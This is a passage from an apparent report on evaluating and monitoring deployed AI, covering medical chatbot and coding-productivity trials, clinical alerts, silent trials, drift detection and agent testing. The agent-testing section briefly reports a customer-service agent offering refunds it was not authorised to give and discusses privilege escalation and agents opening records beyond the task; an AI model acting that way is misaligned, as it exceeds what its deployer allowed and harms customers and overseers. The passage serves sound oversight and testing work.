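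During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model. So roughly a quarter of the cases went wrong because the model never named a condition it could identify from the full description. Users also left about half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers.

To investigate the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

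The second loss occurs when users choose among the models' suggestions. The models named 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random.

Tests without human participants did not reliably predict these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. The researchers also had language models play the patients in place of the human participants. These artificial patients did better than real people, their results varied less, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. The retailer can use artificial customers to find faults in its assistant, but it should not use them to estimate how many real customers will get the right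 answer.

The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache knows more about it and has more reason to persist. The models are also old. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had retired the model in the study and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. A newer model that asks about the missing symptoms could greatly reduce the first loss. OpenAI also cited internal data on how often its models make common mistakes, but those data don't show whether users would act on the right suggestion.

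Medical students have gained much more from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, half of whom could use one. Students with the model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to dismiss, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

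### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 programmers working on their own open-source projects listed the tasks they intended to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

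On average, the programmers' estimates of how much time AI saved them were 40 percentage points too high. A retailer that asks its staff whether the assistant saves them time could get an equally misleading answer, so it should also measure how long their work takes.

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new participants were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include no change in speed, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these estimates.

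According to METR, its trial was missing many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made volunteers harder to find. People who ran several AI agents at once found it difficult to say how long each task had taken.

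*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall. The estimate was 12% for tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. So the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, but were poor judges of how much.

More recently, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI tripled their speed, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work showed it rising by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard that a project barely needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest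 gains in value.

AI tools have improved a great deal since these trials, so the 2025 slowdown can't be used to estimate what programmers gain from them today. Measuring the effect of a tool will also get harder, because once staff depend on it, an organisation can no longer easily find people willing to work without it. It is therefore better to measure how long the work takes before the tool is launched.

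### Trials in clinics

The largest trial of this kind involved about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme between 2021 and 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the standard procedure. In the other, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones, on which the software had marked suspicious areas.

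Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in The Lancet that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard procedure, with no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

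In Kenya, the clinic chain Penda Health worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during visits and alert them to likely errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent doctors reviewed the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

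The researchers attributed these results partly to how well the tool fitted into the clinicians' work and to an active effort to get them to use it. A clinic that only installed the software might benefit less. OpenAI's involvement is a reason to repeat the study independently, and fewer errors in the records are only indirect evidence of better health.

### When people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without checking it enough. Researchers usually measure it by showing people some deliberately wrong suggestions and seeing whether their own answers get worse.

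Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

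Training people to use AI critically does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half received advice without errors, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

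Both experiments were small, and both contained far more errors than a good system would make. Frequent errors may have put participants on their guard, so people may miss an even larger share of errors in daily work, where most advice is correct. But a system that is seldom wrong does less damage in total, even if nobody catches its mistakes.

### Why some combinations help

These studies differ in how the AI got its information. The Swedish software received the whole mammogram, and Penda's tool received the clinician's notes. The chatbots in the British experiment were given only what people without medical training thought to mention. An integrator can sometimes change how the AI gets its information. If the retailer's assistant looks up the order itself, the customer no longer has to know that the dispatch date matters.

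How work is divided between people and software also matters. In Sweden, the software advised radiologists and also determined which images received a second reading. Penda's clinicians made their own decisions first, and the tool alerted them mainly when it found a problem. Both arrangements directed people's attention to the cases that most needed it. A system that gives advice on every case doesn't single out those cases, and people may start to ignore its advice.

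Users also need a way to tell good answers from bad ones, such as training, a source they can check or experience of the system's mistakes. A member of the public who is given a list of three possible illnesses has little basis for judging it. A customer who cannot see the company's records has the same problem.

These explanations fit the results, but most of them come from comparing studies that differed in many ways. Only a few experiments, such as HINT and the two on automation bias, changed the quality of the AI's output while keeping the task the same. A deployer can use the explanations to decide what to try, but it will still have to test the arrangement it chooses.

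### Testing whether users can catch errors

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes, and they can test whether this works. Suppose the hospital recruits 48 nurses for a simulation with 12 invented patients on a copy of the ward's screen. Only half the nurses, chosen at random, see the alert's score. Two of the patients are plainly getting worse, but the hospital has given them falsely low scores.

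Each group makes 48 decisions about these two patients. If nurses without the score call for help in 43 of them (90%) and nurses with the score in 34 (71%), the false reassurance has lowered the rate of calls by about 19 percentage points. The margin of error is about 15 points, and probably larger because each nurse makes two of the decisions. Without the comparison group, the hospital would know that nurses with the score missed 14 calls, but not how many of these they would have missed without it.

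Of the other ten patients, some should have falsely high scores, to show how often nurses call the intensive care team unnecessarily, and most should have correct scores. The hospital can use these patients to estimate both *k* and *c* in the formula above. The nurses should know beforehand that the simulation may contain errors, but not where they are.

The nurse who notices an error also needs the time, the authority and a practical way to act on it. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds shows why testers should time the response while other alarms are sounding. The ward simulation should include interruptions and a realistic number of patients per nurse. The retailer should give staff a conversation in which the assistant has promised the wrong refund, and check whether they spot the promise, correct it and tell the customer.

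The US armed forces call this field human-systems integration. The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition* (2022) divides it into seven domains, which include manpower (how many people the system needs), personnel (what abilities they need), training, and human factors engineering (how well the equipment suits them). The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office treats human-systems integration as a separate part of testing AI, alongside tests of the model, systems integration and operational use.

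The division into domains helps testers work out what to fix. If nurses miss a false score because the screen hides the vital signs it is based on, the hospital needs a better screen. If they see the vital signs but don't know that the score ignores a patient's breathing difficulties, they need training. If they know all this but have 12 patients each, the hospital needs more nurses or fewer alerts. Testers can separate these causes by repeating the simulation with one change at a time, such as half as many patients per nurse.

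## How is a system checked in live work, before and after people rely on it?

Nurses in a simulation know that the patients are invented, so the hospital has to run the alert on live patients to learn how it performs on its own wards. It can do this in stages, exposing few patients to the alert's mistakes until there is evidence that it works.

| Stage | What the hospital measures | Decision that follows | What the stage cannot reveal |
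|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Missed events, false alarms, alerts per day, late or missing data | Repair the alert, abandon it or show it to staff | Whether staff would act on it |
| Pilot on one or two wards | Response times, reasons for ignoring alerts, workload | Fix, stop or extend | Rare harms, and how less willing wards would respond |
| Staged expansion | The same for each new ward, plus patients' outcomes | Continue, wait or change a ward's threshold | Effects that take longer than the expansion |
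| Routine monitoring | Drift, sampled errors, overrides, incidents | Keep, retest, adjust, pause or retire the alert | What would have happened without the alert, unless the hospital keeps a comparison group |

### Silent trials

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia ran a silent trial in its intensive care unit from January to April 2026. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026, *P-WIN deployment*) tested a model that predicts four emergencies, including cardiac arrest and the unplanned insertion of a breathing tube. Every 30 minutes, the model calculated each patient's risk from 550 items in the hospital's records. During the trial, 62 of the 1,005 patients had a total of 99 of these emergencies.

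The researchers fixed the alert threshold beforehand, at the score that had caught 80% of events in records from 2021 and 2022. In live use it caught 73% (95% confidence interval 64% to 81%), so the drop may be due to chance. They also compared the model with the methods the unit already used, a rule-based warning tool and staff meetings every 12 hours to identify high-risk patients.

| | P-WIN | Warning tool | Staff meetings |
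|---|---|---|---|
| Events caught 1 to 24 hours ahead | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Flagged admissions in which the method caught the first event | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Individual alerts followed by an event within 1 to 24 hours | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Average alerts per patient per day | 0.21 | 0.12 | Not applicable |

The second and third rows cover the same alerts. About one warning in eight was right when counted by admission, but only one in 25 when counted by alert, which is how a nurse experiences them. An average patient set off only about one alert every five days, which may be tolerable, but a silent trial cannot show whether nurses would keep responding.

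The trial also showed that the model tended to miss events early in a patient's stay. The events it missed typically happened about 25 hours after admission, and the ones it caught happened after about 151 hours. A hospital that knew this would not rely on the alert for newly admitted patients. A simplified version with 12 inputs caught 69% of events with about the same number of alerts, and the hospital would have far fewer data feeds to maintain.

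Even a silent trial does not show what would happen if nobody intervened. Staff in Philadelphia were still using the old tool and the meetings. They presumably prevented some emergencies that P-WIN had also predicted, and those predictions count as false alarms.

Some silent trials find faults unrelated to medicine. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children of a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model's AUROC had been 0.90 on past images, but it was 0.50, no better than guessing, on 523 kidney examinations in the silent trial. The model flagged every kidney.

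The team first suspected that the model performed poorly because the new patients were younger and had more blockages on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from processed JPEG files, but the new images were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model with the new data, and it scored about 0.91 in a second silent trial. If clinicians had seen the first predictions, they would have received a surgical warning for every infant.

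A silent trial also lets a hospital weigh false alarms against missed patients. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports live results for 2,625 adult patients, of whom 3.3% deteriorated. The model's red alert was correct 60% of the time but caught only 14% of the deteriorations. NEWS2, a standard early-warning score, caught 38% at a threshold of 7, and 16% of its warnings were correct. The new alert would interrupt staff less, but a ward that replaced NEWS2 with it would miss many more patients.

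The length of a silent trial should depend on how common the event is and how far ahead the system predicts it, according to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*. Suppose a hospital expects its alert to catch 80% of patients who deteriorate and wants to measure this rate to within 8 percentage points. It needs about 96 such patients, which means including about 2,900 patients in the trial if 3.3% deteriorate. A small hospital might need a year to reach that number, and the supplier may have released another version by then. Reporting results by month can reveal a decline while the trial is still running. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London reported monthly results for a six-month silent trial, described in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

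Healthcare has no formal guidance for silent trials, which differ widely in terminology and reporting, according to a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026). An international group is developing guidance. According to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, the group wants these trials to cover staff, operations, costs and legal questions as well as accuracy.

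The retailer can run a silent trial too, by having the assistant draft replies to live chats that employees answer themselves. This works well for a customer's first message. After that, the customer is responding to the employee, so the retailer can't see how the chat would have gone if the assistant's reply had been sent.

### Pilots and staged expansion

In a pilot, a few people start using the system's output in their work. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* proposes introducing the system bed by bed or unit by unit, with named recipients for each alert, an agreed response and rules for stopping. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* proposes that hospitals also check whether clinicians understand the output, why they override it and whether it changes their decisions as intended. Neither paper tests its scheme against a simpler one.

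A pilot is usually too small to measure accuracy. If two wards admit 400 patients during a pilot and 3.3% deteriorate, that is about 13 patients. An alert that catches 10 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 46% to 95%. The silent trial gives a better estimate. The pilot is for finding problems in how staff respond to the alert. For example, nurses might respond within ten minutes by day but take forty at night because nobody on the night shift carries the phone.

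Pilot wards are often volunteers with an enthusiastic senior nurse, so later wards may do worse. The hospital can partly correct for this by drawing lots to decide the order in which the remaining wards get the alert. It can then compare wards that have the alert with those still waiting. Without that comparison, it could mistake the end of a bad flu season for an effect of the alert.

Clinical Leader (2026) describes a framework by Jacqueline You and colleagues that models staged deployment on the four phases of clinical trials, which run from safety tests in a small group to monitoring after launch. The comparison is helpful up to a point, because a drug keeps the same formula after its trial, while an AI system, its data and its users can all change.

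### Kinds of drift

| What changes | Hospital alert | Customer-service assistant | Where it shows first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | A new ward admits older surgical patients | The retailer starts selling furniture | Patients' ages or customers' topics |
| The frequency of the target event | Flu doubles the rate of deterioration | A faulty kettle doubles the refund claims | The share of correct alerts or the number of claims |
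| The meaning of a record | The laboratory replaces a blood test | The warehouse redefines "delivered" | A sudden jump in one value |
| The link between inputs and the right answer | A new treatment makes a dangerous pattern less dangerous | The returns policy changes | Outcomes or expert review |
| How people use the system | Nurses wait for the alert before checking a patient | Customers learn which phrases get a refund | Response times, overrides and complaints |

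El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development and found that drift in the data does not always harm performance, and that performance can fall without obvious drift. Schinkel and colleagues (2023) reported stable performance although the clinical setting was changing. Kore and colleagues (2024) found clinically meaningful changes in the data that barely affected overall performance figures. In a study by Chi and colleagues (2022), a model still ranked patients fairly well while its predicted probabilities became less accurate. Less accurate probabilities can cause problems for a hospital that acts on a fixed threshold, even if the model's AUROC has not fallen.

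Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect because nobody has to wait for outcomes. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital imaging platform that logs every input, output, time, model version and clinician response. Each model has a label giving its intended use, known failures, results by patient group and the date of its last revalidation. Staff cannot see a model's output until the model has this label and has been through a silent trial. A doctor can see from the date whether the evidence is two months or three years old.

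In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) say that existing monitoring is manual, sporadic and reactive. They want hospitals to use formal statistical tests that need few expert-labelled cases. This is a position paper, so it does not show that such tests catch problems sooner in a working hospital.

There is little evidence on repeated local validation. The 18 studies that El Arab and colleagues found came mostly from high-income countries and leaned towards radiology, and only some followed systems in live use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a method, meant to run on limited resources, for validating lung-scan software after installation. It notes that community hospitals lack the money, physics support and standardised scanning of academic centres. These hospitals may need local tests the most,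 since their scans are less likely to resemble the developer's.

### When the supplier changes the system

A supplier may have good evidence that an updated version is better on average, but the earlier experiments on retrained models showed that versions with the same average score can perform differently in a particular setting. The new version's scores may also be distributed differently, so that a cut-off of 97 flags twice as many patients as before. The British government framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* therefore calls for a new test whenever the model, its data or the software that feeds it changes.

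The hospital can run the new version without showing staff its alerts while they continue to use the old one. Suppose both versions score the same 1,000 patients and disagree on whether to alert for 30 of them. Doctors need to review only those 30 cases to compare the versions, and they should not know which version made which decision. If they agree with the new version in 20 cases and the old one in 10, the new version is probably better, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. This comparison will not find mistakes that both versions make, so the hospital should also repeat its ordinary tests.

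Suppliers do not always allow time for this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in NIST's 2025 workshops described difficulty keeping up with rapid vendor releases and checking new features in products they already used. If the retailer's supplier gives a week's notice before replacing a language model, the retailer could run its fixed test cases, then send the new version a small share of conversations with refunds switched off.

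### How quickly can monitoring detect a decline?

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale effects. For the first category, they report that practitioners lack agreed baselines, thresholds for action and a reliable set of correct answers to compare outputs with. The retailer can set its own baseline by having staff review a random sample of conversations.

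Suppose they review 200 a week and normally find errors in 5%, or about 10. The number varies by chance, so the retailer sets an alarm at 20 errors to avoid constant investigations. If the error rate stays at 5%, a false alarm will occur about once in seven years. But if it rises to 8%, the expected number of errors is 16, and the chance of seeing 20 or more in a given week is about 18%. The alarm would then take five or six weeks on average to sound, and there is a 45% chance that it wouldn't sound in the first four.

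An alarm set at 16 errors would have a 54% chance each week of catching the rise, but it would also produce a false alarm about every five months.

A cumulative chart, often called a CUSUM chart, makes better use of the same numbers by carrying small excesses forward. The retailer chooses a reference value of 13, halfway between the 10 errors it normally expects and the 16 it wants to detect. Each week it updates a running total:

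new total = old total + this week's errors − 13, or zero if the result is negative.

It investigates when the total reaches 10. If four weeks bring 15, 17, 14 and 18 errors, the totals are 2, 6, 7 and 12, so it investigates in the fourth week, although no single week reached 20 errors.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms at 5% | Average time to notice a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 errors in a week | About 7 years | 5.6 weeks |
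| 16 errors in a week | About 5 months | 1.9 weeks |
| Cumulative total of 10 | More than 7 years | About 4 weeks |

None of these rules is best for every system. A hospital might prefer the limit of 16, because catching dangerous errors early is worth spending an afternoon on a false alarm. The retailer could also use a cumulative chart for ordinary errors and investigate every wrongful refund individually.

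The calculations assume that reviewers recognise errors and that the sample is random. At three minutes per conversation, reviewing 200 takes ten hours a week. An overall count can hide a serious problem in a small group. If 20 of the 200 conversations are in Spanish and their error rate triples to 15%, the expected total rises only from 10 to 12. To detect this, the retailer would have to review extra Spanish conversations and chart them separately.

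### Why a successful alert can look inaccurate

Outcomes are harder to interpret when staff act on the system's warnings. Suppose the hospital alert flags 200 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate without help, so its warnings are right 40% of the time. If staff prevent 30 of those 80 events, the log will contain 50 events among the 200 flagged patients, and the alert will appear to be right only 25% of the time.

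The alert's recorded sensitivity falls too. If another 20 patients deteriorate without an alert, the true sensitivity is 80 out of 100, or 80%, but the log shows 50 out of 70, or 71%. If staff responded even better and prevented 60 events, the log would show only 10% of alerts as correct and a sensitivity of 50%.

A manager who took these figures at face value might switch off an alert that was preventing harm. Retraining carries a similar danger. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, and the blood pressure stays up, so the prediction seems to have been wrong. If engineers retrain the model on such records, it may learn that these patients were never at risk. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled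 tools* warns that such updates can remove useful signals.

Treating patients in response to a model's alerts can make the model look much less accurate than it is. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose real accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms and the recorded share of correct alerts was about 65% too low.

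The share of unflagged patients who deteriorate remains a usable figure. As long as the system influences treatment only through its alerts, these patients are treated as they would have been without it. In the example, 20 of the 1,800 unflagged patients deteriorate, or 1.1%, whether or not staff respond to the alerts. An increase in that share deserves attention, although it could also mean that patients have become sicker.

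**Held-back comparison groups.** The most direct remedy is to hide the alert for randomly chosen patients and track what happens to them. If the hospital hides 10% of its 200 alerts, about 8 of those 20 patients would be expected to deteriorate. The estimated deterioration rate would then be 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would require hiding about 92 alerts.

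Ansari and colleagues compare this to a permanent or recurring randomised trial. Such a trial is easiest to justify during the first expansion, when nobody knows whether the alert helps. Once staff depend on the alert, hiding a warning may put a patient at risk or deny them attention that others receive. An ethics committee could reasonably approve a short comparison after a major update but refuse a permanent one. For the retailer, sending a random 5% of routine questions straight to employees raises few such concerns.

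In a sampled expert review, doctors read a patient's record up to the moment of the alert, without seeing what happened next, and judge whether the patient needed urgent attention. This way, a good warning isn't counted as an error just because treatment succeeded. But the review takes doctors' time, they will sometimes disagree, and they can't know what would have happened without treatment. They also need to read some unflagged records to look for missed events. A random 100 of the 1,800 unflagged records would contain only one missed event on average, so it makes sense to sample more heavily among patients whose scores were just below the threshold.

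**Statistical correction.** Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the alert prevented and add them back. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 patients would have received early treatment before the hospital had the alert, and 160 receive it now. If treatment prevents an event in half of those who get it, the 60 extra treatments prevented 30 events. The corrected share of correct alerts is

(50 + 30) ÷ 200 = 40%.

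The method recovered the true figures in the researchers' simulations, but its result depends on the estimated effect of treatment. If treatment actually prevented an event in only a quarter of patients, the right answer would be 32.5%. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which makes the effect hard to estimate from records, and nobody can fully test whether the estimate accounts for this. The current version also handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not suit an alert that updates its score every 30 minutes.

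Cumulative charts add up whatever errors the log contains, so they do not solve the problem by themselves. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues that builds a correction into such a chart, but in simulations the correction became less effective as clinicians trusted the model more. The hospital could also track deaths and emergency transfers directly. These outcomes matter more than the alert's accuracy, but they can improve because of a mild winter or stay the same because nurses ignore an accurate alert.

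A sensible combination for most hospitals would be a random comparison during the expansion, regular expert review afterwards, and close attention to events among patients the system did not flag.

### User reports and incident records

Staff can notice problems that monitoring charts miss, because charts cover only what someone chose to measure. A nurse may notice that the alert stops sounding whenever a patient moves to another bed, which a weekly accuracy figure would not show. El Arab and colleagues found that the more informative monitoring studies combined performance figures with operational signs. Cook and colleagues (2026), for example, tracked how often staff used an imaging system, whether scans reached the right model, and what users said about the system. They responded to problems by changing the routing rules or replacing a model.

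User reports are a poor measure of how common errors are. A participant in the NIST workshops said people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Some people never report a problem because it takes too long or they don't know that they can. The number of reports may fall because the system has improved or because staff have given up on it. A button on the alert screen that automatically attaches the patient's score, the time and the software version would make reporting easier, and telling the nurse what came of her report gives her a reason to report problems again.

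An incident record should let someone reconstruct the event. For the hospital alert, it would include the inputs, the score, the software version, who received the warning, what they did and whether the patient was harmed. The hospital should also record near misses, such as a falsely low score that a nurse caught in time. Because these records contain personal data, the hospital has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

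The British framework suggests counting incidents and measuring how long it takes to detect and resolve each one. It also suggests tracking the share of decisions that people override and the share they later reverse. A high override rate may mean that the model is bad or that staff don't trust it. A very low rate may mean that the model works well or that staff are accepting everything without checking. Reading a few overridden and accepted cases each month helps to show which explanation is right.

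### Who can stop the system?

One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The hospital needs an answer before launch, because a problem may appear at three in the morning. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* proposes that hospitals suspend a system when required inputs are missing or its performance falls outside agreed limits. The rules for the hospital alert might look like this, with illustrative limits.

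| Event | Immediate action | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|
| No new vital signs for 30 minutes past the expected time | Hide the score and tell staff to assess patients without it | The software, automatically |
| An alert shows the wrong patient's name | Switch off the alert on every ward | The senior nurse on duty |
| The cumulative chart reaches its limit | Review 100 recent cases within a week | The monitoring team |
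| Reviewers confirm that performance is below the agreed minimum | Restore the previous version or switch off the alert | A named senior doctor |

It should be easier to stop the system than to restart it. The senior nurse can switch it off if she suspects a fault, but only the named doctor should switch it back on, after seeing evidence that someone has fixed the fault. If the nurse fears blame for a false alarm, she may wait too long to switch it off.

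Rolling back to an earlier version works only if the hospital has kept that version with its thresholds and settings, and if the version still fits the current data. A version from before the laboratory changed its blood test may do worse than the faulty new one. If its supplier has withdrawn the old language model, the retailer might not be able to roll back. It can still switch off the refund tool or send all conversations to employees, though neither step recovers money the assistant has already paid out.

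Pausing also has risks. Nurses who have relied on the alert for a year may check patients less often, and the British framework warns that staff can lose the skills they need to take over. The hospital should therefore practise working without the alert, measure how long a complete shutdown takes, and decide who will make the extra checks. The retailer needs to know how many employees to call in if the assistant stops on the busiest day of the year.

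## How does testing change for general-purpose assistants and agents?

The hospital alert has one function and the retailer's customer-service assistant has a handful, so testers can list what each is supposed to do. Such a list is much harder to make for a general-purpose assistant that a company gives to all its staff. One employee may use it to translate a contract and another to reconcile invoices. If the assistant is an agent, meaning it uses other software to carry out tasks in several steps, it may send the contract or change the invoices itself.

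The developer, deployer and user together set the intended function. The developer decides what the product can do in general and what it should refuse. The deployer's instructions narrow this, for example to company business. The rest comes from each user's request, which testers cannot see in advance. "Sort out the Henderson refund" leaves open whether the agent should investigate, recommend or pay. Agents can also go beyond a clear request. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which a customer-service agent meant to give delivery updates also offered cancellations and refunds, though it was in no position to do so.

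One practical approach is to divide the test plan into two parts. The first covers the tasks staff most often give the assistant, which the deployer can identify from logs and interviews. This part will always be incomplete. The second covers limits that should hold during any task, such as never sending customers' data outside the company. Testers can write these limits without knowing every task, but they should test them on very different tasks.

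### When users become integrators

Suppose an employee in the retailer's finance department connects a general assistant to the shared mailbox and the order database so that it can list refund disputes every Friday. She has done an integrator's work by choosing the data, granting the permissions and writing the instructions, though she probably doesn't think of it that way. The retailer's technical staff may not know that the connection exists.

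Permissions that are harmless separately can be risky together. An agent that can both read the order database and send emails can send a customer's address to a stranger, which it could not do with either permission alone. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations, so technical staff cannot test every set that users might put together.

Many people already adapt agents in this way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) analysed the use of Codex, an OpenAI agent originally designed for software development. It found that 26.6% of users used "skills", which let people share instructions for complex work, and that more than 10% ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Sharing a skill also spreads its mistakes,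 and a colleague who adopts the finance employee's instructions may have access to more sensitive data than the employee had when she tested them.

According to Singapore AISI, Singapore's Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI addresses the dangers of erroneous actions, unauthorised actions and privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than it should have. All three depend partly on what users connect to the agent, so a deployer cannot rule them out by testing only the product it bought.

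The retailer's technical staff could limit the access that any user can give the agent, and offer a few connections that they have already tested together. The finance employee could then test the agent on her own task. She knows which disputes reached the mailbox last month, so she can check the agent's list better than the technical staff could. Until the list is right, the agent should be able to read but not send or change anything.

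### Results for each task

An overall success rate means little for a product with thousands of uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

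As with the hospital alert, an average over both kinds of task would depend on their mix and would not help a manager decide which work to hand over. The retailer has no training runs to monitor, so it can learn little about its own tasks even from the separate figures, except that success can vary greatly within one organisation.

Longer tasks were harder, but the agents improved at both lengths that OpenAI compared.

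| Time a person would need | Completed without help in March 2026 | Completed without help in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the increase does not measure the gain in capability alone. Any deployer that relies on its logs has this problem. The success rate will rise if staff stop assigning tasks that the agent fails, and drop if they grow confident and assign harder ones. A fixed set of test tasks avoids this problem, as long as the deployer keeps any new tasks separate.

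Testers should count tasks that succeeded with human help separately from those that succeeded without it. In data OpenAI published in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A deployer should therefore record how many minutes of help each task took. Singapore AISI also suggests measuring the cost per successful task. If an attempt costs $4 and one in four succeeds, each success costs $16, and someone also has to spend time finding and clearing up the three failures.

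Public rankings are a weak substitute for these measurements. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of coding ability, are broken. But measuring every task separately takes many runs. Fifty runs for each of 20 tasks add up to 1,000, and a score of 80% on any one task would still have a margin of error of about 11 points. It makes sense to begin with the tasks that are most common or could do the most damage.

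### Judging what an agent did

An agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Suppose a retailer owes a customer $30 and its agent pays her $30. The final state is correct, but the agent may have opened the records of four other customers with the same surname before paying her. Testers need the log of its tool calls to check whether it did.

How strictly they should judge the path depends on the task. Singapore AISI recommends checking the exact sequence of steps when an agent has to follow a fixed procedure. For open-ended work this would penalise agents that found another good route, so it is better to check milestones and the final state. The retailer might require only that the agent confirms the customer's identity before it pays and opens nobody else's records. Its tests could look like this:

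| What to check | Test | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Compare the payment log with the expected entries | One refund, for the right amount |
| Path | Read the log of tool calls | The identity check came first, and the agent opened only this customer's records |
| Permissions | Request an $80 refund when the limit is $50 | The refund tool rejects the payment, whatever the agent asks for |
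| Tool failure | Make the returns policy unreadable | The agent stops or passes the case to staff |
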